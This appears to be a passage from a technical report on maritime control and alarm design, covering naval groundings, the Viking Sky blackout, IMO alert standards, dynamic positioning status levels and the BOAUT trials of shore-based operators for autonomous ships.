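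The crew would have seen the mode if they had glanced at the autopilot panel. The navy's standard procedure for a thruster failure should also have led them to check that the ship was under manual control, according to the New Zealand Defence Force's *Details from interim Court of Inquiry report into HMNZS Manawanui incident released* (2024). They regained full control after about ten minutes, when they disengaged the autopilot. At 10 knots a ship covers half a mile in three minutes, so the *Manawanui* was probably on the reef by then.

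International Business Times' *High-Tech Navy Ship Crashed And Sank* quotes a remark that "muscle memory" should have made the person in control lean over and check the panel. Such a habit is hard to rely on when someone already has a convincing explanation and the shore is getting closer. The Court of Inquiry's final report of April 2025 found 12 contributing factors besides the direct causes, according to the New Zealand Defence Force's *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking in Samoa* (2025), and deficiencies in training were among the underlying problems.

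A designer could make the autopilot switch off whenever someone moves a manual lever, as braking cancels cruise control in a car. The *Manawanui* would then have turned. But an accidental nudge would also switch off the autopilot, perhaps without anyone noticing. Touch screens carry this risk. Technicians sometimes disabled the ones on American destroyers because stray taps moved the rudder. A loud message that the lever is inactive, with a button beside it to take control, seems safer.

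### Telling lost control from a broken machine

On both ships the crew had evidence that would have exposed their mistake, but it was scattered over several instruments. One display could bring together the position of the operator's control, the order that reaches the machinery, and the machinery's response. Differences between these readings would point to different faults:

| Reading | Likely cause | First action |
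|---|---|---|
| The wheel moves but the rudder order does not | Another station or the autopilot has control | Take control |
| The order changes but the rudder does not | The steering machinery has failed | Switch to reserve steering |
| The rudder moves as ordered but the ship turns the wrong way | Uneven thrust, current or wind | Check the throttles and speed |
| No fresh reading arrives from the ship | The data link is slow or has failed | Follow the lost-link procedure |

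The helmsman on the *McCain* would have found his problem in the top row, and Sanchez, who was looking at a centred rudder on a turning ship, would have found his in the third. Like an independent position check, the comparison works because it does not start from the operator's theory about what has failed. It is a design proposal, though, and needs a trial with people who are busy and have been told nothing about the fault.

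On uncrewed boats, control can also fail between the boat and the software that directs it, because different companies may supply the two. Jeans reported for Reuters on two mishaps in US Navy tests in the summer of 2025. In July a drone boat stopped unexpectedly off California. While officials tried to fix its software, a drone boat from a different manufacturer hit it and vaulted over its deck. A few weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing that boat's captain into the water.

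A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that software failures and human error had caused both mishaps, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. This account comes from one anonymous source, and the Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment. It does not establish that any operator was confused about a mode, but it suggests that a display fed only by the autonomy software could incorrectly show what the boat will do. A separate towing mode that blocks engine commands would be a sensible precaution whatever caused the acceleration.

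### Modes that tell an operator who must act

"Computer-assisted" and "backup manual" describe software, so a helmsman can't learn from them who is steering or who may take over. ISO/TS 23860, an international vocabulary for autonomous ships, comes closer with four operator control modes. For the ship in the strait, monitoring might mean watching the voyage, strategic control choosing a new destination, tactical control ordering a course and speed, and direct control moving the rudder. Neurohr, Saager and colleagues (2025) use this vocabulary in their work on hazards at ROCs, *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers*.

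These terms describe how an operator is involved, not who has control. *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS* (Rødseth and Wennersberg, 2023) notes that an operator can be monitoring both when the automation has control and when the operator does. A screen that reads only "monitoring" would therefore leave a remote operator unsure whether to act.

Rødseth and Wennersberg argue that either the automation or the operator has control at any moment, and that autonomy is present only when the operator can safely attend to something else. They define this with two times. The maximum response time, *T*<sub>MR</sub>, is how long the operator needs to understand the situation and take over safely. The minimum deadline, *T*<sub>DL</sub>, is how far ahead the automation can reliably predict that it will not need the operator. The automation may have control only while:

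*T*<sub>DL</sub> > *T*<sub>MR</sub>

They call this constrained autonomy, because the automation confines itself to conditions in which it can still give enough warning. It is one of three practical modes in their scheme:

| Mode | Who has control | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|
| Operator exclusive | Operator, perhaps with automated help | Be ready to intervene immediately |
| Operator assisted | Operator, while automation can do the steering | Pay continuous attention, with short absences at the operator's own judgement |
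| Constrained autonomous | Automation | Respond to an alert within the agreed time |

Suppose a ship's radar reliably detects other vessels 6 miles away, and the ship and another vessel could approach each other at a combined 20 knots. They would meet in 18 minutes. If the ship must start to avoid the other vessel four minutes before that, the operator won't be needed for at least 14 minutes while the radar screen is empty. That is plenty of time for an operator ashore who needs five minutes to take charge, but not for an officer asleep on board who needs 20. If heavy rain cuts the reliable range to 2 miles, the available time falls to two minutes, so the operator ashore has to take charge before it drops below five.

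Rødseth and Wennersberg think an ROC operator would very likely need less than a minute, an estimate they base partly on research with car drivers. Experiments with ship operators, covered in a later section, are a better guide. The criterion also depends on the automation's ability to predict problems. The engine in the strait stopped without warning, so the automation could not have calculated a deadline. For sudden failures, the fallback state has to keep the ship safe for at least as long as the operator needs.

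Allowing only one party to have control at a time does not ensure that the crew knows who has it. The *McCain*'s software always assigned steering to a single station and tracked which one, but the sailors did not know which station had it.

*Exploring the MASS-DoA2 control-switching mechanism* (Zhang, Mu and colleagues, 2025) examines how control should pass between the operator ashore, the navigation system and the crew on ships that are controlled remotely with some seafarers on board. The team reviewed guidelines for autonomous ships, built a questionnaire from the results and surveyed captains and researchers. They identified 11 situations in which control should switch, suggested who should take over in each and how, and set out an order of priority.

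An agreed order would help when two people try to take control at the same time. On the *McCain*, whoever pressed the red button last took control of the steering. But a questionnaire can only collect judgements about what makes a good procedure, so it cannot show whether a tired operator would follow one with a tanker a few hundred metres away.

### Transfers that fail safely

Requiring confirmation at both ends of every transfer, the obvious remedy for the *McCain*'s accident, can still leave a crew unsure who has control. IMCA's *MAIB* describes an accident on a British ferry whose crew exchanged control by pressing a button at a console and confirmed the exchange by pressing it again. If the joysticks at the two consoles were out of line, the system blocked the transfer and sounded a tone. One morning the master thought he had handed over control and set his joystick to zero. The tone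 continued, neither he nor the helmsman knew who had control, and the ferry slowed and swung to port. As they tried one console after another, control passed back and forth many times.

Gard describes a similar problem on a ship in a river. A faulty relay threw the rudder to starboard while the autopilot was steering. The crew tried to return to manual control, but the system first required them to line up a steering dial with the actual rudder position. The ship and a quay suffered significant damage.

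Such alignment rules prevent jumps like the one when aft steering on the *McCain* took over with its order at 33 degrees left. A better solution is a bumpless transfer, as control engineers call it, in which the receiving station automatically adopts the current rudder order and keeps it until the new operator deliberately changes it. With it, the *McCain*'s rudder would have stayed slightly to the right when the lee helm took over, and the ship would have held its course for a while. This would have made the accidental transfer harder to notice, so the system would also have to announce it at both stations.

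Two stations cannot both confirm a transfer of control when one of them is out of action. The Navy allowed for this by letting other stations seize the steering, and an autonomous ship faces the same problem when its data link fails. Emergency takeover therefore needs its own control, separate from the ordinary transfer menu. American regulations already require something similar for automated machinery. The eCFR's *Manual alternate control systems* requires manual controls to work in an emergency and to include a means of overriding automatic ones.

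The *McCain*'s red button would have met this need if the crew had understood it. A label such as "Steer from here" would indicate where control will go, which the button's formal name, "emergency-override-to-manual", does not. The button should do the same thing in every mode and at every station, and crews should practise with it. Consoles should also be consistent with one another. The New Zealand ferry *Aratere* grounded in June 2024, a month after its owner fitted a new steering control system to four of its five bridge consoles. In an interim report, investigators cited the bridge team's lack of knowledge about the steering system, according to MarineLink.

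The cases support the following rules for an interface. The rules are inferences from accidents, and none rests on a trial comparing interfaces. Two-ended confirmation has at least been used on ships, with the mixed results described above.

| Rule | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Every station shows, in large type, who has control of each function | The *McCain*'s crew overlooked a small label |
| Moving an inactive control produces a message that names the active one | Both naval crews mistook an inactive control for a broken machine |
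| Ordinary transfers need confirmation at both ends | The NTSB found that backup mode allowed a one-sided transfer; the ferry shows that confirmation can also confuse |
| The receiving station adopts the current order | Aft steering's old order swung the *McCain*'s rudder left; alignment rules obstructed two other crews |
| Linked controls move together and stay linked | The *McCain*'s throttles separated during the transfer |
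| One emergency control always brings command to the person who presses it | The NTSB found that the red button would have restored steering |
| Crews avoid rearranging controls close to other ships | The NTSB found that doing so raised the risk on the *McCain* |

A later section covers the MASS Code's requirements for transfers of control. However an ROC operator's screen shows who has control, the information comes from a message the ship sent some time earlier, so it may be out of date. The *McCain*'s label did not have this weakness because it was on the same ship as the steering.

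In the strait, a navigator ashore might press "take steering" just as the data link fails. If the screen shows "navigator" in control as soon as the button is pressed, the navigator will turn a wheel that does not steer the ship. The label should change only when the ship confirms the transfer, and the screen should show how long ago the last confirmation arrived. If confirmations stop, the label should change to "control unknown" within a few seconds. The software on board needs a rule, agreed before departure, for when to resume steering by itself and how the navigator gets control back once the link returns.

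## Standard alarms and status levels, from the Viking Sky to dynamic positioning

On the afternoon of 23 March 2019, the cruise ship *Viking Sky* lost propulsion and steering in a storm off Hustadvika, a notoriously dangerous stretch of the Norwegian coast, with 1,374 people aboard. Unlike the crews of the *McCain* and the *Manawanui*, its engineers correctly believed that their machinery had failed. But they did not know why, and the roughly 1,000 alarms that went off in the first ten seconds did little to help them. They needed 39 minutes to get both propulsion motors working, and by then the ship had drifted to within about a ship's length of running aground.

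### Too little oil

*Loss of propulsion and near grounding of Viking Sky* (2024), by the Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority (NSIA), traces the blackout to a shortage of lubricating oil. Four diesel generators supplied the ship's electric propulsion motors, and one was out of service with a broken turbocharger. The oil tanks beneath the other three held about 3 cubic metres each, roughly half as much as when the shipyard delivered the ship. As the ship pitched and rolled, the oil moved away from the suction pipes and the pumps drew in air. The oil pressure fell, and the protection systems shut down the engines. The tanks were also badly designed, but simulations suggest that the engines would probably have kept running if the crew had filled the tanks to the highest level the engine maker recommended.

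The first low-level alarm for the oil had sounded at 01:11 the day before, for generator 2's tank, and cleared after little more than a minute. More followed on the day of the blackout:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:02 to 09:04 | Four low-level alarms for generator 4's oil tank; an engineer acknowledges each, and all clear within a minute |
| 13:37 | Low oil pressure alarm on generator 4, which also clears within a minute |
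| 13:40 | Very low oil level alarm on generator 1, which clears within 8 seconds |
| 13:45 | Generators 4 and 2 shut down |
| 13:56 | Engineers restart generator 2 |
| 13:58 | Generators 1 and 2 shut down, and the ship blacks out |
| 14:00 | The captain sends a Mayday and orders both anchors dropped, but they do not hold |
| 14:12 | Engineers begin pumping oil into the tanks |
| 14:22 | Generator 2 supplies the main switchboard again |
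| 14:31 | The port propulsion motor runs |
| 14:37 | Both motors run, with enough power for 1 to 5 knots |

The engineers had stopped trusting the level alarms because readings from the remote gauges that triggered them often differed from hand measurements. The crew therefore began measuring by hand every watch instead of once a day. These checks were independent and systematic, but the engineers only recorded the results. They had no threshold to compare them with because the management company had never told them how much oil the tanks needed.

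The crew also lowered the alarm settings over the years, probably to reduce the number of alarms. Generator 1's alarm was set at 4.5 cubic metres in February 2017 and 3.0 that July, and by the day of the accident it was below 2.3. Any engineer could change a setting, and the system kept no record of who had changed it or why.

### A thousand alarms with one priority

The alarm system gave every alarm the same priority, so an open refrigerator door ranked the same as an engine shutdown. About 150 alarms, or one every minute and a half, sounded during the four-hour watch that began at 08:00. The engineers were used to this. Of the alarms, 88 were tank gauge warnings that came and went within two minutes. A brief fault in a pressure sensor that the gauges shared probably caused all 88.

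The first two generators stopped at 13:45. The reason took about eight seconds to appear on the screen, and some 50 other alarms arrived in that time. An engineer who spent two seconds on each alarm would have needed 33 minutes to read those from the first ten seconds after the blackout.

To restore propulsion, the engineers had to work out a sequence that the alarm system did nothing to explain:

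1. Recognise that low oil pressure had stopped the engines, and pump more oil into the tanks.
2. Reset the shutdown alarm at the engine itself before starting it there, and reset it again in the control room to regain remote control.
3. Match each generator's speed to the one already running before connecting it, while the waves kept changing the load on the propellers.

Several attempts to restore power failed because the engineers took the steps in the wrong order. The ship had an automatic recovery system, but it needed a standby generator, and none was available because one generator was broken and the other three were in use. The crew had practised for blackouts, but never for this scenario.

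NSIA attributes only part of the delay to the alarms. The control system's engine diagrams had marked the oil faults with red triangles since the first shutdowns, 13 minutes before the blackout. The engineers were mainly using those diagrams, yet they did not start adding oil until 14 minutes after the blackout. They may have concentrated on restarting the engines without asking why they had stopped, but this was hard to establish without a sound recording from the control room. Better alarms would probably have saved some minutes, and so would practice, but the investigation's findings are not enough to determine how much of the 39 minutes was due to the alarms and how much to lack of practice.

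Two earlier accidents in the same report suggest that the alarm problem is a recurring one. Before an explosion cut the power on the liner *Queen Mary 2* in 2010, the duty engineer had been accepting about one alarm a minute. Alarms pointing to the failure came 36 minutes before it, and he accepted those too. At an oil refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before an explosion.

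### What four alert priorities require

The IMO had two standards that dealt with alarms when the *Viking Sky* was built. IMO's *Code on Alerts and Indicators, 2009* (2009), resolution A.1021(26), gave general guidance for the whole ship. IMO's *Adoption of Performance Standards for Bridge Alert Management* (2010), resolution MSC.302(87), sets out in more detail how a bridge should present and handle alerts. "Alert" is the general word in both, and "alarm" is the name of one priority:

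| Priority | Meaning | What the operator must do | Presentation on the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency alarm | Immediate danger to life or the ship, such as a fire | Act immediately | Mainly by sound |
| Alarm | A hazard will follow without action, as with a steering fault | Attend and act immediately | Flashing light and a sound until someone acknowledges it |
| Warning | Not hazardous yet, but may become so | Attend immediately; no immediate action | Flashing light and a brief sound |
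| Caution | Something out of the ordinary | Be aware of it | Steady light, with no need to acknowledge |

When someone acknowledges an alert, its flashing light turns steady and stays on until the fault is gone. If someone silences an alarm without acknowledging it, the sound normally returns after 30 seconds. A warning that nobody acknowledges repeats or becomes an alarm within five minutes. These rules ensure that somebody has pressed a button, but not that they understand the fault. On the *Viking Sky*, for example, the engineer on watch acknowledged one low oil alarm after two seconds and did nothing more.

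Bridge Alert Management also sorts alerts into three categories according to where a person can deal with them. Category A alerts, such as a collision warning, require someone to look at the radar or chart. For category B alerts, the message on the central alert panel gives enough information to respond. Category C alerts come mostly from the engine room, and the bridge crew can silence them temporarily but cannot acknowledge them. On a ship with no people aboard, the designer would have to assign someone ashore to acknowledge category C alerts.

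The standard has two rules for handling large numbers of alerts. Grouping arranges alerts on the panel, with the highest priority first. Aggregation merges several alerts of the same kind and priority into one line, which sounds again with each new fault. An operator can silence an aggregated alert but cannot normally acknowledge it, because one press could then dismiss faults that nobody had read. The standard also recommends no more than one alert for each situation, where practicable. Following this recommendation would have reduced the *Viking Sky*'s 88 tank warnings to one message about a pressure sensor.

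However, the standard applied only to the bridge. The 2009 Code applied in the engine room, and it classed almost any machinery malfunction as an "alarm". A designer who followed the Code literally could still have ended up with hundreds of alerts at the same priority.

Even the bridge rules would have handled the low oil alarms badly. Under these rules, an alert moves from the screen to a history list when its fault clears. As a ship rolls, the oil in its tank rises and falls past the sensor, so the alarm comes and goes, and the screen looks normal each time it clears. An engineer needs to see the alarms together to recognize that four from one tank in about four hours form a pattern. A better rule for such cases would keep the alert on the screen after, say, the third repeat in a watch and show the count.

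The two standards also defined "warning" differently. In the 2009 Code, a warning required "no immediate attention or action", while in Bridge Alert Management it requires immediate attention but no immediate action. One organisation gave the word both meanings within six months, although a standard indicator is supposed to mean the same thing to every operator.

### New rules in 2025 and work on the engine room

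The IMO has since replaced the 2009 Code with the *Code on Alerts and Indicators, 2025*, adopted as resolution A.1204(34). The *Proposal to transfer the output Review of the 2009 Code on Alerts* (2024), from the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), had pointed out that the rules cited in the 2009 Code had changed and that new ones had appeared. The Council of the EU (2025) had instructed member states to support the new Code and the withdrawal of the old one.

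A standard for engine control rooms will take longer. According to DNV's *IMO Sub-Committee on ship design and construction (SDC 12)* (2026), the IMO began work on one in January 2026 because of the *Viking Sky* incident and plans to finish it by 2028. The Norwegian Maritime Authority's *Response to the NSIA report on the Viking Sky incident* had rejected some of the investigators' conclusions and recommendations, but the authority helped bring the alarm problem to the IMO.

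Other ships have the same problem. Lloyd's Register's *From research to regulation* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 40 million events from ships' alarm logs, including one burst of 4,000 alarms in ten minutes. The society's Asger Schliemann-Haug, who led the research, calls an alarm "a request for a human response". On this view, an alarm of any colour has failed if it arrives too late for a person to act on it.

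IMarEST (2026), the professional institute for marine engineers, warned the IMO meeting against copying the bridge rules for engine rooms. It said that bridges have people on watch all the time, while engine rooms are staffed only part of the time and faults there spread from one machine to the next. It blamed problems with engine-room alarms on nuisance alarms, alarms that never clear and poor rules for suppressing the alarms that a fault sets off. This seems right, because most of the *Viking Sky*'s 1,000 alarms were consequences of the blackout and did not need to sound, though sorting them into four priorities would have helped.

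A remote operations centre looks more like the engine room than the bridge in this respect. For the engineer at Horten, a flood from one of the three ships could bury a single important alarm from another. (A later section covers the alert requirements in the MASS Code.)

### Dynamic positioning and the next failure

Dynamic positioning, a technology from the offshore industry, uses computers and thrusters to hold a vessel in place, often with no anchor, while it drills, lays pipe or supports divers. If it drifts, it can tear a pipe from a well or drag a diver, so the crew needs to know in advance whether the vessel could stay in place after a failure. Alarms normally report something that has already gone wrong, but dynamic positioning adds one that can warn the crew while everything still works.

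IMO's *Guidelines for Vessels and Units with Dynamic Positioning (DP) Systems* (2017), circular MSC.1/Circ.1580, divides these systems into three classes. A class 1 vessel may lose position after a single fault. A class 2 vessel must hold position after any single fault in an active component, such as a generator or a thruster. A class 3 vessel must also hold position after a fire or flood in any one compartment. For classes 2 and 3, a single inadvertent act by the operator counts as a fault if it is reasonably probable. By that standard, designers would have had to guard against the accidental transfer of steering on the *McCain*.

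Vessels in classes 2 and 3 need software for consequence analysis, a continuous test of whether the vessel could hold its position after its worst single failure. It works as follows:

1. Engineers study how each part of the system can fail, identify the single failure that would do the most damage to position keeping, and confirm the result in trials.
2. The manufacturer's engineer sets up the software with that failure.
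3. During work, the software measures the average thrust the vessel is using against wind, waves and current, leaving out brief peaks.
4. It calculates whether the thrusters that would remain after the failure could produce the same force and the same turning effect.
5. If they could not, it starts a timer, and if the shortfall persists it sounds an alarm.

Suppose a vessel has two groups of thrusters that can each produce 400 kilonewtons (kN), and wind and current push on it with 450 kN. With both groups running, the vessel can produce 800 kN, so it holds its position with 350 kN to spare, and an operator looking at its position would see nothing wrong. If one group fails, the other is 50 kN short. A 10,000-tonne vessel would then drift about 9 metres in the first minute and 36 metres in the first two, ignoring water resistance. The software therefore has to sound the alarm while both groups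 are running normally.

The limit that matters is 400 kN, the thrust left after the worst failure, and not 800. But an alarm at 400 kN may come too late, because it takes time to stop work. If *T* is the remaining thrust, *g* the rate at which the load is growing and *t* the time needed to stop safely, the crew should begin to stop when the load reaches:

*T* − *g* × *t*

If the wind is adding 2 kN a minute and it takes 30 minutes to bring the divers up, the crew has to start at 340 kN to finish by the time the load reaches 400 kN. A crew that waits for the consequence analysis alarm will start later. IMCA's *DP Consequence Analysis* (2022), a note from the offshore contractors' association, says that the classification society DNV recommends delaying the alarm by three minutes so that brief changes don't trigger it. The alarm would then sound at 406 kN. The divers would be up half an hour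 later, after 33 minutes in which the loss of one thruster group would have pushed the vessel off position.

For work that takes a long time to stop, the IMO's guidelines call for an extra function that simulates how much thrust would remain as the weather changes. The operator enters the weather trend by hand, so the simulation's accuracy depends on the forecast.

### Status colours and agreed actions

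Before the work begins, the crew and the company agree on what they will do as conditions worsen. The IMO calls the resulting document activity-specific operating guidelines. It lists the limits on weather, equipment and operations for one activity at one place. The IMO's text does not prescribe colours, but offshore companies commonly use four. For the vessel in the example, the guidelines might look like this, with numbers that are again illustrative:

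| Status | Meaning | Trigger | Agreed action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | The vessel can survive its worst single failure | Load below 300 kN and all equipment working | Carry on |
| Blue (advisory) | A limit is getting closer, or a minor fault has occurred | Load of 300 to 340 kN, or one of three position sensors lost | Tell the master and the dive supervisor; decide together whether to continue |
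| Yellow | The vessel is in position but may soon be unable to survive another failure | Load above 340 kN, or one thruster group lost while the other still holds | Stop work and bring the divers up |
| Red | The vessel is losing position or is about to | Position outside the agreed limit, or load greater than the available thrust | Start the emergency recovery of the divers at once |

An alert priority shows the operator how urgently to deal with one fault, while a status colour describes the state of the whole vessel. The people responsible decide what to do at each colour in advance, when nobody is under pressure, so in yellow the operator does not have to weigh the cost of stopping against the chance of a failure. The client may still complain about the lost hours, but the operator can point to a document the client has seen.

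Green status means that the vessel could withstand a failure now, so even a vessel with no faults can be yellow because of the wind.

The colours depend on the vessel's setup. The Marine Technology Society's *DP Operations Guidance Part 2 Appendix 2* (2012), for construction vessels, requires a detailed risk analysis before a crew works in a mode with less redundancy than the vessel's class provides. According to IMCA, the consequence analysis must also take account of the accepted modes. If a crew connects two power systems that the software treats as separate, the worst single failure may be larger than the one the software is testing, and the screen may stay green when it should not. This is a form of mode confusion in which the software's model of the setup can be wrong, as well as the crew's.

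### Whether the alarm comes in time, and whether people act on it

The incidents point to a weakness in the consequence analysis alarm more than in the operators' response. IMCA wrote its note after reviewing the position-keeping events that vessels had reported for 2020. In several incidents, operators had received many other alarms showing that the system was near its limit before the consequence analysis alarm sounded. In some, a series of large waves pushed the vessel off position before the alarm sounded, because the software leaves out brief peaks.

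IMCA concludes that operators should not rely on consequence analysis alone, and that under good operating guidelines, work should normally stop before the alarm is needed. It also warns that an intermittent alarm still means the vessel has passed its limit. The same advice could have helped the engineers on the *Viking Sky* interpret their oil alarms.

IMCA's note does not report how often crews stopped work when their guidelines required it, and such figures are hard to find in public. Incident reports would not be enough to produce them, because a crew that stops at yellow has no incident to report, and one that keeps working has little reason to mention it if nothing goes wrong. A company could get better figures from its own data logs by comparing when the status colour changed with when work stopped.

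The *Viking Sky* gives some reason to doubt that people always carry out an agreed action. Its heavy-weather checklist had 44 items, one of which was to optimise the oil levels in the generators' tanks. The deck log recorded the list as complete at 13:17, 41 minutes before the blackout, but nobody had added any oil since the ship left Tromsø two days earlier. "Optimise" gave the engineers no number to reach, and with no known minimum they may honestly have thought the levels were fine. An instruction to fill each tank to a stated level would have been much harder to tick off by mistake. (A later section covers checklists for emergencies.)

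### What an autonomous ship could borrow

Testing whether a ship could withstand its next failure would be useful on any ship with a remote crew, as the *Viking Sky* shows. The rules for passenger ships required it to be able to lose one of its two engine rooms and still make 6 knots into a gale, which took 8,824 kilowatts. Each engine room could normally produce 11,760 kilowatts, but with its large generator broken, the aft room could produce only 5,040. Losing the forward room would have left the ship 3,784 kilowatts short. Software could have shown this shortfall at the quay in Tromsø. Nobody on board mentioned the rule to investigators, and the company had no procedure for a generator being out of service.

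This warning might have kept the ship in port, but it would not have detected the low oil that caused the blackout. The oil was low in every running engine's tank, and NSIA thinks the ship could have blacked out even with four generators. A test of the worst single failure assumes that the remaining equipment will work, so it can miss a common-cause failure like this one. A later section discusses such failures.

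For a ship under way, the most useful margin may be time. In the strait described earlier, a one-knot current would carry a ship without power to the shore in about ten minutes. If the remote operator needs three minutes to understand the failure and a backup motor needs four to start, the ship has three minutes to spare. If the current rises to two knots, the ship would reach the shore in about five minutes, two minutes before the backup motor started. Its status should then turn yellow, even if the engine is running perfectly, and the agreed action might be to wait outside the strait, start the backup motor in advance or have a tug alongside.

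The calculation is only as accurate as the recovery time used in it. The *Viking Sky* drifted at about 4 knots, so it would cover about 2.6 nautical miles during a 39-minute recovery. A planner who assumed that the automatic system would restore power in a minute or two would have thought a tenth of a mile was enough. Recovery times should come from unannounced drills with equipment missing.

Other parts of dynamic positioning carry over less well. Its task is only to keep the vessel in place, and software can calculate the margin as a force. There is no equivalent calculation for how close a navigation system is to mistaking a kayak for a wave. The system can report its own confidence, but that confidence may be high even when it has missed the kayak. Fog, heavy rain, a dirty camera and the amount of small traffic are measurable, so a designer could use them as rough triggers for blue or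 yellow. Because these triggers would be judgements about risk, the screen should not present them with the same precision as a thrust margin.

Stopping is also simpler in offshore work. A diving vessel that goes to yellow status brings its divers up and can then move clear. A cargo ship in a strait can't stop as easily, because it would still drift and get in the way of other ships. Each stretch of the route therefore needs its own response to yellow status, and for some stretches the only good response is not to enter.

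The operator of a dynamically positioned vessel is on board and has specific training, and the IMO's guidelines require a control station with a good view of the vessel's limits and surroundings. An operator ashore depends on the data link, so one of the Bridge Alert Management rules is unsafe to copy. Under that rule, when the central panel loses contact with a system, it shows a warning and removes that system's alerts from the active list. This is reasonable on a bridge because the equipment still sounds its own alarm a few metres away. In an ROC, it would remove the alarms of a ship in trouble from the screen just as the link failed. The last known alerts should stay on the screen, greyed out and marked with their age, and the ship's status should change to "unknown".

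Most dynamic positioning operators also handle only one vessel. If the strait calculation allows three minutes for the operator to respond, that figure holds only when the operator is free. An engineer who is already restarting a generator on *Therese* cannot respond to *Marit* in three minutes, so *Marit*'s margin shrinks even though nothing on *Marit* has changed. Software in the ROC could account for this by changing the other two ships' status to yellow whenever one goes red, with the agreed action being that a second operator takes them over.

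## The BOAUT trials of operators ashore

The Swedish research project BOAUT (Boundaries of AUTonomy) studied what a person ashore could do about a hazard that nobody had listed in advance. Dynamic positioning software, by contrast, can test a vessel against its worst single failure because engineers have already listed the possible failures. KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, ran the project in 2020 and 2021 with partners including the software company Carmenta, according to KTH's *BOAUT*.

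### An operator for the hazards designers missed

BOAUT assumed that owners will put an autonomous ship into service only once they trust it to handle every identified hazard. If the engineers know that fog can blind the cameras, for example, they must give the ship a safe response to fog before it sails. The remote operator is there to handle whatever the engineers missed. Asplund and Ulfvengren (2022), who describe the trials in *Engineer-Centred Design Factors and Methodological Approach for Maritime Autonomy Emergency Response Systems*, argue further that if a ship cannot bring itself to a safe state, its engineers must have overlooked the hazard or misunderstood its consequences.

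The premise is too strong for ships now in service. Any designer would foresee an engine failure in a narrow strait, and an owner might still rely on a person ashore to call the tug. The premise is still useful because it isolates the hardest part of the operator's job, which is dealing with hazards that nobody foresaw and so nobody could write a checklist for.

An operator could add safety in three ways:

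- **Taking over** when much of the ship's automation has broken down.
- **Helping** a ship whose automation still works, by supplying knowledge that its software lacks.
- **Noticing** that a ship is in danger when its systems have not signalled any problem.

The project excluded ships that do not call for help because their software fails to detect that they have left their design limits. Asplund and Ulfvengren expected that finding such ships would require research on data analysis and diagnostics, which was outside the scope of their study. This is a large omission, since the autopilot on the *Royal Majesty* followed a false position for more than a day without raising an alarm.

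The gap was somewhat smaller in practice because the shore centre in the trials had its own warning software. In five of the ten scenarios, this software alerted the operator to a danger that the ship's software had not recognised. The trials did not test a failure that both the ship and the shore centre missed.

### Eight practitioners and ten scenarios

Eight people from the Swedish Maritime Administration and the Swedish Transport Administration took part in sessions of up to three hours. Seven had a shipmaster's degree and one was a marine engineer. Their experience in the maritime sector ranged from more than 5 years to more than 25. Five had worked in a VTS.

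They used a Carmenta traffic-monitoring system centred on a sea chart, which combined the live positions of real ships with simulated autonomous ones. An operator could select a simulated ship to open its camera and radar pictures and a colour-coded diagram of its components. The researchers had scripted ten scenarios:

| What happens | Ship's response |
|---|---|
| A component fails | Chooses a new route |
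| A component fails | Keeps its route |
| The engine, position broadcasts and radar fail in turn | Changes its route after the engine and radar failures |
| A restricted area lies ahead | Chooses a new route |
| Another vessel is on a collision course | Chooses a new route |
| Another vessel is on a collision course | Does not recognise the danger |
| A new route avoids a vessel but crosses a restricted area | Does not recognise the restricted area |
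| Someone declares a temporary restricted area | Does not recognise it |
| Several vessels are on a collision course | Does not recognise the danger |
| Bad weather puts several autonomous ships at risk of grounding | All but one choose new routes |

Each participant saw three to five randomly chosen scenarios, and every scenario was used at least twice. The participants did not know what had gone wrong. They thought aloud, explaining their reasoning as they worked, while interviewers asked questions. If they wanted information that the display lacked, or wanted to phone somebody, an interviewer stood in for that source or person and answered. This let the researchers learn what an operator would look for, including sources the researchers had not thought of.

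A single session can prove that an experienced mariner may misread a particular warning. It cannot show how often this happens. Even if three people out of three handle a scenario correctly, the true failure rate could be as high as 63 percent (the upper 95 percent confidence limit, 1 − 0.05<sup>1/3</sup>). The sessions also reveal little about speed. Asplund and Ulfvengren report that the conversations felt unhurried, which encouraged careful analysis, and an operator with a ship drifting towards the shore would have no such calm. (The next section covers experiments that measured takeovers.)

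The researchers wanted to know why people accepted or rejected the ship's behaviour. They didn't compare displays or set out to evaluate the screen, and they placed no weight on whether a participant solved a scenario.

### A plausible route for a damaged ship

One scenario began with an autonomous ship following its planned route. It then went as follows:

1. Components on the ship fail, and its software calculates a new route.
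2. The ship sends the operator a health message, the new route and the reason for the change.
3. The shore system looks up the fault and increases the safety margin around the ship.
4. If the larger margin overlaps a hazard, the shore system sends another notification.

A participant dismissed the warning without realising that several components had failed. The participant checked the new route, found no other ships on it and judged it correct. The route no longer ended at the original destination, but the participant thought this was a detail that somebody could correct later. The actual problem was that the damaged ship would have trouble getting through a narrow strait.

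The participant carefully checked the route against other traffic, but the danger came from the condition of the ship. Suppose a ship 15 metres wide normally needs 50 metres of clear water on each side. It needs 115 metres in total, so it can pass through a strait 150 metres wide. If a steering fault raises the margin to 80 metres, the ship needs 175 metres and no longer fits, but the route on the chart looks the same.

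The notification should therefore put the fault next to its consequence, for example "Steering reduced: needs 175 m, strait is 150 m". Approving the route should not clear the fault, because these are separate decisions.

When an interviewer asked what would happen if there were other ships in the passage, the participant said that somebody would have to follow the ship by camera, or perhaps steer it. The participant already had the necessary knowledge, but nothing on the screen had prompted them to use it.

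### Kayaks, divers and ordinary explanations

In another scenario, the ship alerted the operator to a group of kayaks. The participant dismissed the alert because kayaks should be easy to recognise on camera and radar. When the interviewer asked whether there was really no need to worry, the participant described how one paddler might hesitate or turn back, splitting the group so that the ship's course correction was no longer enough. An operator who saw this could "help the system a bit".

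A navigation program might well miss that possibility, which someone who has spent years among small boats can think of in seconds. But experience also led the participant to dismiss the alert. Several participants said that ships meet all the time and that an autonomous ship has to manage this alone. That is reasonable as a general rule, but in several instances they did not investigate what had caused a clear warning about a meeting. When a boat appeared that was not broadcasting its position, one participant missed the change in the sensor data, saw the boat on camera and was satisfied that the ship had already corrected its course.

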